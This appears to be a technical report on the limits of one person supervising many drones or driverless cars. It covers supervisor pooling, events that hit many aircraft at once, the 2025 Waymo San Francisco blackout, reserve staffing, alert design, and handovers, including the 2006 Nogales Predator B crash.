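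Low average workload can even coincide with longer queues or poorer situation awareness. In example sessions that Saephan and Sadler plotted from their air taxi simulation, queues of radio calls often grew longer when the pilot was least busy overall than when the pilot was moderately busy, because the calls came in clusters. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that Wing's pilots had their lowest workload when two crewed aircraft approached in overlapping periods, but their situation awareness fell.

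Supervisors who share their aircraft can absorb most overlaps. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), a study of self-driving cars that may need remote help when merging, gives a formula for the share of vehicles that find nobody free:

share without help = (Aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᵏ ÷ k!)

Here k is the number of supervisors and A is the average number of vehicles that need help at any moment. For one supervisor with 20 drones, A is 0.167 and the supervisor is already busy for about one event in seven. If five supervisors share 100 drones, the ratio is still 1:20, but A is 0.83 and all five are busy for only about one event in 700. On these figures, pooling supervisors helps far more than modestly reducing the number of drones per supervisor.

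### Events that hit many aircraft together

Both formulas assume that events are independent, meaning that trouble with one drone doesn't make trouble with another more likely. A common-cause event breaks that assumption. The m:N Working Group lists possible causes, including the weather, the command link, satellite navigation, software, traffic management services and the operations centre. These causes put different demands on the supervisor.

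There is usually some warning of bad weather, and one command can stop further launches, but the drones already in the air still have to land. A strong headwind drains their batteries faster, which leaves less time to make decisions for all of them at once.

When a mobile network fails, the drones lose contact with their supervisor, so they can't get help. Each one follows its programmed response, and somebody then has to find out where they all went. If satellite navigation fails instead, the drones may still be able to call for help, but neither they nor the supervisor can be sure where they are. The authorities might also cause the failure themselves. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, noted that US federal agencies reportedly jammed signals at the 2009 presidential inauguration to prevent remote-controlled bomb attacks.

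An airspace closure affects every drone in the area at the same time. A large closure could affect many more drones than the two or four that pilots rerouted in NASA's San Diego simulation, and the new routes might all pass through the same remaining gap.

A software fault can appear in every aircraft running the same version as soon as they meet the same conditions. This is especially serious because the failed software may be what normally lets the aircraft fly without human help. A wrong setting can have a similar effect, and one contributed to the triple-intruder alert in Asylon's flight tests.

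If the control room loses power or staff have to evacuate, nobody is watching the drones, though the drones themselves may be working normally. Colleagues at the next desk can't take over, because they have lost their screens too.

Adding staff in proportion to the average number of calls doesn't provide enough people when many drones call at once. Suppose that once every 100 hours a storm makes 50 drones call together, and each needs five minutes of help. That adds only two and a half minutes of work to the average hour, or about 4% of one person's time. But when the storm arrives, one person would need more than four hours to answer every call, and five people would need 50 minutes.

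*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) modelled a support centre for driverless cars where requests arrive in large batches. When batches came more often, the staff needed grew more slowly than the traffic. Los Angeles, with about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis, needed about 1.8 times as many operators. But when the batches doubled in size, the staff needed exactly doubled. Treating batches as only a higher average rate of requests always left the centre understaffed. The batches in the model came mainly from software that split one car's request into many tasks for different people, but the mathematics also applies when many vehicles call at once.

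Goodall considered an extreme case in which every car in the United States drives itself and needs five minutes of remote help once every 397 hours. Working in shifts, 19,072 remote operators could support them all. By the same estimate, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If a lockdown made them all need help at once, the last cars would wait about 35 minutes, even if every operator in the country helped only cars in Boston.

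Researchers have not yet agreed on how to test situations in which several aircraft need help at once. A subgroup of the m:N Working Group has discussed replacing m:N with m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, and wants to simulate how exceptions accumulate for one person. According to Aptima, the subgroup was still developing its methods ahead of the March 2026 meeting.

### The San Francisco power cut

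The clearest documented case involves cars. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city and parts of the mobile network failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

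Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to its California regulator. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, told cars to park, and brought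 them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, an average of about two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. It appears to have confused stops with cars when it also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

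The number of stops is an uncertain measure of the harm. Waymo pointed out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. But the count doesn't show how long the cars blocked traffic, and Waymo declined to give that time at a city hearing in March 2026.

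SFCTA reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction. The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency workers use to reach Waymo, so they had trouble getting through when they needed a car moved.

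Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's timeline supports that. The cars could usually cross a dark junction, but a rule designed for a small fleet made them send too many questions to the same group of people. Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend the service.

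Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. That should help in the next power cut, but it removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. This approach also depends on knowing the type of emergency in advance. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

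The same backlog would be worse for a drone fleet, because a hovering drone may have only minutes of battery left, whereas a car can wait at a junction for an hour.

### Responses and where they break

The best protection is a safe action that each aircraft takes automatically, such as returning, landing or holding position. This works for any number of aircraft, as long as the action is still safe when they all take it at once. Stopping was reasonable for one Waymo car, but not for a street full of them. If thirty drones fly home together and only one can land each minute, the last will have to circle for about half an hour.

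Automatic actions can also create new conflicts. In one of Petty and Ghatas's scenarios, a drone heading for an emergency landing crossed another drone's route. For the hardest scenario, the researchers accepted that drones might come too close together and relied on onboard avoidance software to keep them apart.

When people do have to help, the order matters. Suppose three drones call at once and each needs four minutes of attention:

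| Drone | Time left | Finished if helped in order of call | Finished if the least time left goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| B | 4 minutes | 8 minutes (too late) | 4 minutes |
| C | 9 minutes | 12 minutes (too late) | 8 minutes |

Triage by time left saves all three drones, while taking them in order saves one. But the rule fails when there are too many to save. If a drone D with 10 minutes left also needs help, a supervisor who follows the rule finishes B and C in time but reaches both D and A too late. Giving up on D at the start would save the other three. Few people would find that easy, and it requires accurate estimates of the time left for every drone. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created its own triage system after the power cut.

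Passing drones to colleagues works well for independent events, as the pooling example showed. In a storm, colleagues are busy with their own drones, and each transfer takes time and carries some risk. A company can reduce the problem by giving each supervisor a few drones in several areas. If four supervisors each have five drones in each of four areas, a storm over one area could affect five of each supervisor's drones instead of all twenty of one supervisor's. However, each supervisor then has to follow four airspaces on an ordinary day.

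Reserve staff are useful only if they can start before the aircraft's batteries run out, so people on call at home can't help in a ten-minute emergency. Reserves have to be on site, know the current situation and have very little to do most of the time. At least some of them also need to be in a different building in case the control room fails.

Staggering launches spreads out take-offs and landings, which are predictable busy periods. A storm can still affect every drone at once, but staggered drones will have different amounts of battery left, so the supervisor can use battery level to decide which to help first. Twenty drones launched together might all run low at the same time. The drawback of staggering is that a few drones will be near the end of their battery whenever a storm comes.

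Capping the number of flights in one area limits how many drones a local storm or closure can affect, but a software fault or failed control room can still affect the whole fleet, wherever it is. A Eurocontrol official told the m:N Working Group that European approvals already limit flights according to the expected workload, including contingencies. How well that works depends on whether those contingencies include many aircraft needing help at once.

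### How much reserve a ratio needs

Suppose every drone must land within a fixed time, and some of them need a person to do it. The calculation has two steps:

drones one person can land = time allowed ÷ time per landing, rounded down

people needed = drones that need a person ÷ drones one person can land, rounded up

Three supervisors might each have 20 drones and 10 minutes to land them, with each landing needing two minutes of attention. Each supervisor could then land five drones, for a total of 15. A reserve supervisor who needed four minutes to reach a desk and understand the situation would have six minutes left, enough to land three more.

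| Share of the 60 drones that need a person | Drones to land | Reserve staff needed | Real ratio, counting the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 15 or fewer | 0 | 1:20 |
| 40% | 24 | 3 | 1:10 |
| 50% | 30 | 5 | 1:7.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 15 | 1:3.3 |

If every drone needs help, the company must employ 15 people in reserve to back up three supervisors, and the saving from a high ratio has mostly gone. If no more than a quarter do, it needs no reserve at all. The point where reserves become necessary is:

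largest ratio without a reserve = time allowed ÷ (time per landing × share that need a person)

With the same times, a 1:100 ratio needs no reserve if at most 5% of the drones need a person's help. These results are best cases because they assume that supervisors notice the emergency at once, share the work evenly and lose no time switching between drones.

The share of drones that need a person is also the hardest number to know, because a single fault can change it for the whole fleet. A company might find over thousands of ordinary flights that 99% of its drones land by themselves, which at 1:100 leaves one for the supervisor. But if a fault disables the automatic landing software across the fleet, all 100 need the supervisor, who can land only five in the ten minutes. Landing all of them would take 20 people, even if everyone were already at their desks, so a company that wants a ratio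 of 1:100 needs drones with a second way of landing that doesn't depend on the same software.

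## Alerts and displays for supervising many aircraft

The reserve calculations assume that supervisors notice every emergency immediately. Nobody can watch dozens of drones at the same time, so the supervisor relies on alerts to find the one that needs help. An alert system that works well for one drone can fail for 50, mainly because each drone adds more false alarms.

### From detection to confirmation

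Asylon's control station, which Anzen tested with six drones, shows how an alert reaches a person. Suppose a helicopter approaches one of the drones. In Ljungren's account, the alert goes through these steps:

1. Software compares the helicopter's distance with an outer and an inner threshold.
2. Inside the outer threshold, the operator gets a caution, which is a tone and a yellow border around that drone's traffic display. A caution means "pay attention", not "act".
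3. Inside the inner threshold, the caution becomes a warning. An alarm sounds, and a red border flashes around everything on the screens that belongs to that drone.
4. The operator finds the drone by its flashing border and orders a descent with a single click.
5. The flight mode on that drone's display changes, which confirms that the descent has begun.

In the simulator, operators struggled to keep track of which drone was which because the names were on the upper screens. Asylon moved the names to a more central place before the flight tests. Operators also missed some flight mode changes, and a few times they didn't send a drone back to its route when it was waiting for a command. A wrong setting on one drone started its automatic descent before the operator's display showed any alert.

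Sound gets attention quickly but is poor at identifying one drone among many. The FAA guidance that Anzen adopted recommends at most four alarm sounds if people have to tell them apart. Four tones can convey how urgent a problem is, but a screen or spoken message has to identify the drone. In Monk and colleagues' simulation, pilots with several aircraft wanted more distinct sounds for when two were in danger at once.

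### Misses and false alarms

Every choice of alert threshold trades misses against false alarms. A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers two nautical miles a minute, so a warning at one nautical mile gives the operator 30 seconds. That is slightly too late under Anzen's timeline, which allowed about 31 seconds: 9 to respond and about 22 to descend. A threshold of two nautical miles gives the operator a minute. But if aircraft cross the area in straight lines at random, about twice as many will enter the larger circle, and many of the extra ones would never have come close to the drone.

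Two thresholds ease the problem because a false caution does less harm than a false warning. The early notice also helps. In Anzen's test with three intruders, the operator responded quickly to the second one, and Ljungren attributed this to the caution that came before the warning. The pilots in Monk and colleagues' study took about 18 seconds to respond to yellow alerts and 10 to red ones, which suggests they used the extra time when they had it.

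A false-alarm rate that is harmless for one drone can be unworkable for a fleet. In this invented example, each drone gives one false alert every two flight hours, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check it:

| Drones | False alerts per hour | Average gap between them | Time spent checking, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 hours | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 5 | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 50 | 25 | 2.4 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

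With 50 drones, false alerts take up about a fifth of the supervisor's time and interrupt other work every two or three minutes. If each drone also has one real problem every 50 flight hours, the supervisor gets one real alert an hour among 25 false ones. The supervisor of a single drone would get the same proportion of false alerts, but only about four in a shift. For the supervisor of 50 drones to be interrupted that rarely, each drone could give only one false alert every 100 flight hours.

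Making the alerts less sensitive would reduce interruptions but cause more misses, which also add up across a fleet. If the system misses one problem per drone every 1,000 flight hours, a fleet of 50 has a missed problem every 20 hours. Better sensors can reduce both false alarms and misses. With automatic avoidance, a false alarm causes only a short detour and needn't interrupt anyone. Automatic avoidance can also be faster. In Anzen's tests, drones that reacted by themselves to an aircraft's position broadcast began avoiding it about five seconds sooner than those that relied on the operator.

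### How people respond to unreliable alerts

In experiments with a simulated drone published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens distinguished compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (getting on with other work while the system is silent). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all, while misses mainly reduce reliance, so people go back to checking everything themselves. A supervisor of 50 drones needs both compliance and reliance, because there isn't time to check every aircraft.

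Anzen's operators heard alarms during routine checks before and after launch, when nothing was wrong. With six drones in different phases of flight, this happened often. The operators also couldn't silence a traffic alert, because the designers wanted them to keep tracking the other aircraft until it had gone. Ljungren concluded that the constant noise distracted the operators and desensitised them to real alerts. The noise also made the safety pilots at the sites harder to hear.

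After the flight tests, Anzen added four requirements:

- Operators can mute an alert by acknowledging it.
- Any new alert sounds even if the operator has muted an earlier one.
- Warnings take priority over cautions.
- Alerts are easy to switch off, but not by accident.

These changes are sensible, but the flight tests came too early to show whether they work. The evidence for desensitisation is also limited because it came from crew comments, not from comparing response times with and without the extra noise.

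### Explaining the drones' decisions

People can also believe an alert too readily. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether explanations help a supervisor understand what several drones are doing. Their display showed a map and live video from a simulated search for a missing person. When a drone changed its behaviour, a message explained why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist.

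Of the 26 students who tried an early version, 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then shortened the messages and placed them beside each drone on the map. They kept the detailed explanations, with pictures from the drone's camera, for decisions in which the drone had low confidence.

In the main experiment, 78 online workers with no drone experience each watched one of five videos, which lasted about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The workers rated their workload on NASA-TLX without its physical demand scale, and answered questions about what had happened:

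| What the drones reported | Was it true? | Median workload | Average share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 66 | 23% |
| Mist | Yes | 72.5 | 62.5% |
| Mist and a person, explained briefly | Only the person | 86 | 39.5% |
| Mist and a person, explained in detail | Only the person | 84.5 | 32% |
| A mechanical failure and a change of route | Yes | 74 | 49% |

Workload was highest when two events coincided and one of the drones had reacted to something that wasn't there. Coinciding events alone don't explain the increase, because the last video also had two coinciding events and its median workload was only 74. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang pointed out that people watching that video didn't need to switch between the map and camera views to check the reports.

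When the drone falsely reported a person, viewers had the lowest workload and the worst understanding. Most knew that the drone had started tracking, but many didn't realise that nobody was there. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the false report. A low workload score can therefore mean that a supervisor has stopped questioning the system.

Brief explanations seemed to work better than detailed ones: 64% of workers given brief explanations were aware of both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. With 78 people divided among five videos, that gap could be due to chance. The clearest success was a blinking icon that signaled the need for manual control after the mechanical failure. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. But participants couldn't control the drones during the experiment, so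 it doesn't show how quickly or how well they would have taken over.

### One map or a panel for each aircraft

Asylon's six monitors gave every drone its own set of panels, which keeps all the information visible but can't scale to 50 drones. The single traffic map in Monk and colleagues' simulation needs less space, but switching it to another aircraft added two or three seconds to a response. Pilots found it useful that each aircraft's small panel always showed safe headings and altitudes, and they wanted the map to switch automatically to any aircraft in danger.

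*FleetScape* tried something similar and had to tone it down. Its mixed-reality headset shows a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying over it, alongside a flat map and a text list of each drone's status. In early versions, when a pilot selected a drone, the view of the city zoomed in on it, turned to face it and followed it. This was quick, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom and a marker above the drone. Monk and colleagues' pilots asked for automatic switching but never tried it, and they might have found the same drawback. It may be safer to open a panel for the endangered aircraft and leave the main map unchanged.

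Six experienced pilots then tested FleetScape with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They sent drones to new places, flew them by hand when satellite navigation failed, and answered questions during three pauses in each seven-minute mission.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
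| Awareness of the drones' condition, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload on a 10-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission but not of the individual drones. They had time to improve the routes with five drones, but with 15, several left the routes to the automation and mostly reacted to alerts. One pilot described running through a mental checklist of spacing, progress, warning sounds and batteries.

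*FleetScape* puts the limit at around ten drones. But almost all of the drop in awareness of the drones' condition occurred between five and ten drones, so five is the better figure where safety matters most. Most of the professional pilots also considered five realistic for actual flights. The lower output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload, because the 15 together covered about 480 of the 532 available points, and some may have been running out of points to cover.

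The study had six pilots, which is too few for precise estimates, and the number of navigation failures rose with the number of drones. It also didn't compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether the city helped pilots supervise more drones.

### Sorting, hiding and grouping

A long list of alerts is easier to use if the most urgent come first. *FleetScape* recommends this, and suggests that a drone with both a low battery and no satellite navigation should rank above one with a minor fault. The ranking should also account for the time left to act, as in the earlier triage example. A single list may be better than several. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), most operators found separate lists for the drones' alerts and the software's advice inconvenient because there were so many alerts. The designers merged the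 two into one list with two colours.

Hiding normal aircraft reduces clutter but makes it harder to notice when one is slowly going wrong. FleetScape shows drones the pilot hasn't selected as simple markers, which is a reasonable compromise because they stay on the map.

Grouping alerts helps most when a single cause affects many drones at once. If a mobile network fails, one message that 50 drones have lost contact is more useful than 50 separate alarms. The message should also list any drone that isn't responding as planned, since a drone with a second fault could otherwise go unnoticed in the group. FleetScape's pilots proposed grouping drones by the building they were inspecting. None of these experiments compared grouped alerts with separate ones.

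After dealing with one aircraft, a supervisor has to catch up on the others. The DRACO study of such interruptions has no public results yet. A short list of changes, such as "Drone 14: traffic clear for 40 seconds, still holding", could help. It would remind the supervisor of unfinished tasks that have no alarm, such as returning an aircraft to its course, which pilots in Monk and colleagues' study did late.

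### What a display can hide

A serious objection to all these designs is that they can direct the supervisor's attention only to problems that somebody thought of in advance. A supervisor who looks where the display points is less likely to find the others. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang accepted that ranking explanations by importance could leave operators unaware of some of the drones' actions, but thought the trade-off necessary. But their rule left out the detailed explanation when a drone was confident, and in one of the videos a confident drone reported mist that didn't exist.

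One reply is that a supervisor without guidance would miss even more. Most of the students who saw every explanation in full couldn't keep up, even with only a few drones to follow. This is a good argument for some guidance, but it doesn't show that any particular display highlights the right things.

Alerts don't have to depend on a list of known faults. Anzen required an alert whenever a drone's altitude was wrong by more than 50 feet, whatever the reason. It also required drones to fly home after 30 seconds without a valid signal from the control centre, which protects them even if the operator's computer has frozen. These rules can catch problems that nobody predicted, as long as the problem changes something the system measures. They wouldn't catch the false report of mist, because that drone was following its software correctly.

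To catch errors in a drone's report, somebody has to compare it with the camera picture or another source. Supervisors could do this for a few drones at a time, chosen at random and including ones that seem normal. At ten seconds each, checking all 50 would take more than eight minutes, which is too slow to catch an emergency but quick enough to find a drone that has been misreporting for an hour.

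## Handing an aircraft from one operator or station to another

Handing an aircraft to a colleague is the obvious remedy when a supervisor has too much to do. But the handover takes up both people's attention, and a mistake can leave the aircraft with two people in charge or with none. Handovers also happen for reasons other than overload:

| Reason | Does the person change? | Does the control station change? | Time available |
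|---|---|---|---|
| A shift ends | Yes | Not if the next person takes the same desk | Plenty |
| The aircraft enters another region | Yes | Usually | Plenty |
| A specialist takes a troubled aircraft | Yes | Usually | Little |
| A workstation fails | Not necessarily | Yes | Little |

Changing the operator creates different risks from changing the station. A new operator may not know what the aircraft is doing or that it has an intermittent fault. A new station may send the aircraft different settings, even if the operator stays the same. The radio link can also change while the operator and station stay the same, for example when a drone switches from a mobile network to a satellite. If contact drops during the switch, the drone may start its programmed flight home.

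*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) lists in-flight transfer of control from one location to another as one of three types of flight-control problem, and illustrates each type with accidents. The FAA published the study in April 2006, the same month as a crash that shows how a change of station can go wrong.

### The crash near Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a Predator B, the aircraft the Air Force calls the Reaper, to patrol the southern border. General Atomics, which makes it, supplied the pilots. The control station in Sierra Vista, Arizona, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, while a border agent worked the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could move to the second. One lever had a different function depending on what its console was controlling:

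| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The lever on the camera console was normally in the middle.

*Brief of Accident* (2007), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened on the night of 25 April 2006. A new pilot took over at 3 am after a normal briefing, and that handover went smoothly. Shortly afterwards the pilot's console froze, and the pilot switched control to the second console, which was used for the camera. The checklist required a pilot in each seat, and the pilot had to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching. The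 pilot, who told investigators about being in a "hurry", did neither. The second console's lever was still in the middle, so the switch cut off the engine's fuel.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why. The engine data that normally appear on the pilot's main display weren't showing on the second console. An alarm sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and a technician thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot believed the second console had frozen too. They shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its programme for a lost link, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route.

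Without a working engine, the aircraft couldn't climb, and it sank too low for the ground antenna to reach it. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic ignition didn't work without that link. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. CBP had allowed the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building. The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B, and hadn't completed the training module on airborne handovers.

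The checklist would have prevented the crash, but it was a weak defence against a known hazard. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before that flight took off, and nobody had found the cause. In 2004 the engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had stopped after the same kind of switchover, though that crew restarted it. In April 2012 an operator in Seychelles caused another accident by shutting off a Reaper's engine with the lever, according to the U.S. Air Force.

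The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. It asked CBP to have the system modified so that pilots couldn't stop the engine by accident, and to find out why the consoles froze. It also called for clearer warnings, ranked by urgency, better emergency training and a readily available backup pilot.

After the crash, somebody proposed a lock that would block a transfer while the two consoles' levers disagreed. The NTSB couldn't judge it because CBP and General Atomics hadn't released the details. A lock is a better safeguard than a checklist because it works even when the pilot is in a hurry. It would need an override, though, since a frozen console might not report its settings correctly.

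A supervisor whose desk freezes with 20 drones in the air has to move all of them, whereas the Nogales pilot had only one aircraft to move. A delivery company's desk has no fuel lever, but its alert thresholds or emergency landing plans could differ from those on the next desk. An aircraft with a wrong setting may also fly normally just after a handover. The U.S. Air Force found that in a 2012 Reaper crash in Nevada, a misconfigured throttle put the engine into reverse thrust only after the pilot turned off an autopilot mode.

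### NASA's handoff study

NASA has studied handovers between people mainly by asking experts. *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, reports on discussions with 13 experts: six air traffic controllers, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and a flight dispatcher. The experts talked through 25 scenarios by video call over eight days in May 2022. The pilots and dispatcher went first, the controllers then discussed the same material separately, and both groups met on the last day. The imagined aircraft were uncrewed cargo planes, from the single-engine Cessna 208 to the larger ATR 42. Only two scenarios focused on handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

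Handovers were so common partly because the researchers assumed that different pilots would handle the ground, the airspace around an airport and the cruise, so a flight could change hands four times. Dividing the work this way lets each pilot get to know one area well, but the handovers add work. Suppose a cruise pilot has five aircraft and keeps each for an hour. The pilot accepts five and releases five every hour, which takes up 17% of the pilot's time if each handover takes one minute. With ten aircraft, handovers take up a third.

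In *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report* (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023), pilots thought they could manage five to ten aircraft in cruise and two or three in the busy airspace around a major airport, but only one during a missed approach, when a plane breaks off its landing. If one of a pilot's three aircraft near a major airport misses its approach, the pilot must immediately hand over the other two, and the nearest colleagues may already have three each.

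The experts favoured making planned handovers at fixed points where little is happening. One example is the boundary between two air traffic sectors, after the pilot changes radio frequency but before the first call to the new controller. They also wanted departing aircraft handed over before entering the runway, and arriving aircraft before lining up to land.

They were less clear about who should take aircraft in an emergency. Wolter and colleagues listed standby pilots as good practice, but the shorter paper describes the idea as poorly supported because it uses staff inefficiently. All these proposals are informed opinions, since nobody in the study handed over a real or simulated aircraft.

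### A safe handover, step by step

The experts' suggestions and the lessons of Nogales fit into seven steps. A failure at any step can leave it unclear who is in charge.

1. Choose the aircraft and the receiver. The experts imagined software that would list colleagues who had time and already worked in the same area. If a request goes to several people at once, two may accept it, or each may assume that another has. It should go to one named person at a time.
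2. Check that the receiver has spare capacity. The experts suggested a score based on the state of each pilot's flights and the pilot's own workload rating. The receiver should be able to look at the flight and refuse it. If the software treats silence as acceptance, the aircraft may go to someone who hasn't noticed it.
3. Brief the receiver. The briefing covers position, height, speed, faults, nearby traffic, and instructions from air traffic control. Software can fill in the list, but the receiver should verify every item. The sender stays in charge throughout. Otherwise the receiver may start giving commands too early, or both may be too busy talking to watch the aircraft.
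4. Match the control settings. If they differ, the receiver may be officially in charge but unable to control the aircraft properly, as at Nogales. If the old station stays active, two people can send conflicting commands.
5. Transfer authority. The sender offers the aircraft and the receiver takes it, both aloud and with a visible signal. If the sender lets go at the offer instead of the acceptance, nobody is in charge in between.
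6. Confirm the transfer. The receiver sends a harmless command and checks that the aircraft responds, and both screens show the receiver's name. If the confirmation gets lost, each person may think the other has the aircraft. The sender should therefore keep watching until it arrives, while the system accepts commands from only one station.
7. Keep a way back. The sender stays for a few moments, with the old station ready. The two should agree on how the sender would take the aircraft back and when the sender will stop watching. Otherwise both may react to the same problem, or the receiver may rely on someone who has already left.

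In an overlap, the receiver first watches the sender fly, and the sender then watches the receiver. According to Wolter and Davikoff, not all the experts supported this, because it ties up two people and could limit the number of aircraft per pilot. Some pilots also wanted to hand over the controls before full responsibility, which would briefly leave one person flying and another accountable. The experts couldn't agree on when legal responsibility should pass, or on whether each new pilot would have to sign for the flight while it was in the air. Signing could delay a handover.

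If a supervisor collapses, there's no time for a briefing. The experts suggested updating electronic notes throughout each flight so that a colleague could use them to take over.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who share a pool of aircraft must also keep track of who is responsible for each one, and calls for a standard handover method. Keeping track is harder when the receiver works elsewhere and can't look over the sender's shoulder. *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams* (Oldham, Ruff and colleagues, 2024) describes screen panels developed for teams in different places, including one for requesting a transfer.

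### Why handover is a weak cure for overload

An overloaded supervisor has to spend time on the briefing before getting any relief. The time needed to recover that cost is:

break-even time = time spent briefing ÷ share of attention the aircraft was taking

If a briefing takes one minute and the supervisor checks the drone for 5 seconds in every 30, or a sixth of the time, a handover saves time only when the drone has more than six minutes left to fly. For a highly automated drone that takes 1% of the supervisor's attention, the break-even time is 100 minutes, which is probably longer than the whole delivery. Handing over ten such drones in a single one-minute briefing would cut the break-even time to ten minutes.

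The receiver also spends that minute listening, so the team loses two minutes in total. Even then, the receiver knows less about the aircraft than the sender did and may miss a problem the sender would have caught. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, lost awareness caused most of the waiting even without handovers between operators. Handover therefore works best early, while the sender can still brief the receiver properly. The NASA experts suggested that dispatchers could warn pilots of bad weather or runway closures so that the pilots could hand over aircraft before becoming overloaded.

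Software can make handovers easier. In *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues tested a tool that let people select several vehicles and hand them to a colleague at once. People handed over more often when they had the tool and when more things went wrong. They also felt they could take longer over each problem. The study shows that people will use such a tool under pressure, but not that the tool made the vehicles safer.

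Software could also reassign aircraft without asking the supervisor, but an Army experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did simulated flight tasks, some of which automation could take over. They understood the situation better when they chose to hand over a task than when the system forced them to. This is only indirect evidence about handovers between people, because the aviators were handing tasks to automation. Waiting for the supervisor to ask is also risky, because an overloaded person may ask too late.

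### Which aircraft to pass on

At first, the pilots in NASA's study mostly wanted to keep the troubled aircraft and hand over the healthy ones, reasoning that a healthy flight is quicker to explain. They made exceptions as the discussions went on. A healthy aircraft approaching a busy airport may be harder to hand over than a troubled one in quiet cruise. The pilots also saw no need for a handover when an aircraft lost its control link while joining the traffic at a small airport, because their workload might fall.

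Their preference makes sense for the small numbers they discussed, but it becomes impractical at high ratios. Suppose two supervisors have the same number of aircraft, and one of those aircraft develops a fault that needs someone's full attention:

| Aircraft each | If the healthy ones move, the receiver has | If the troubled one moves, the receiver has |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 healthy | 3 healthy and 1 troubled |
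| 20 | 39 healthy | 20 healthy and 1 troubled |

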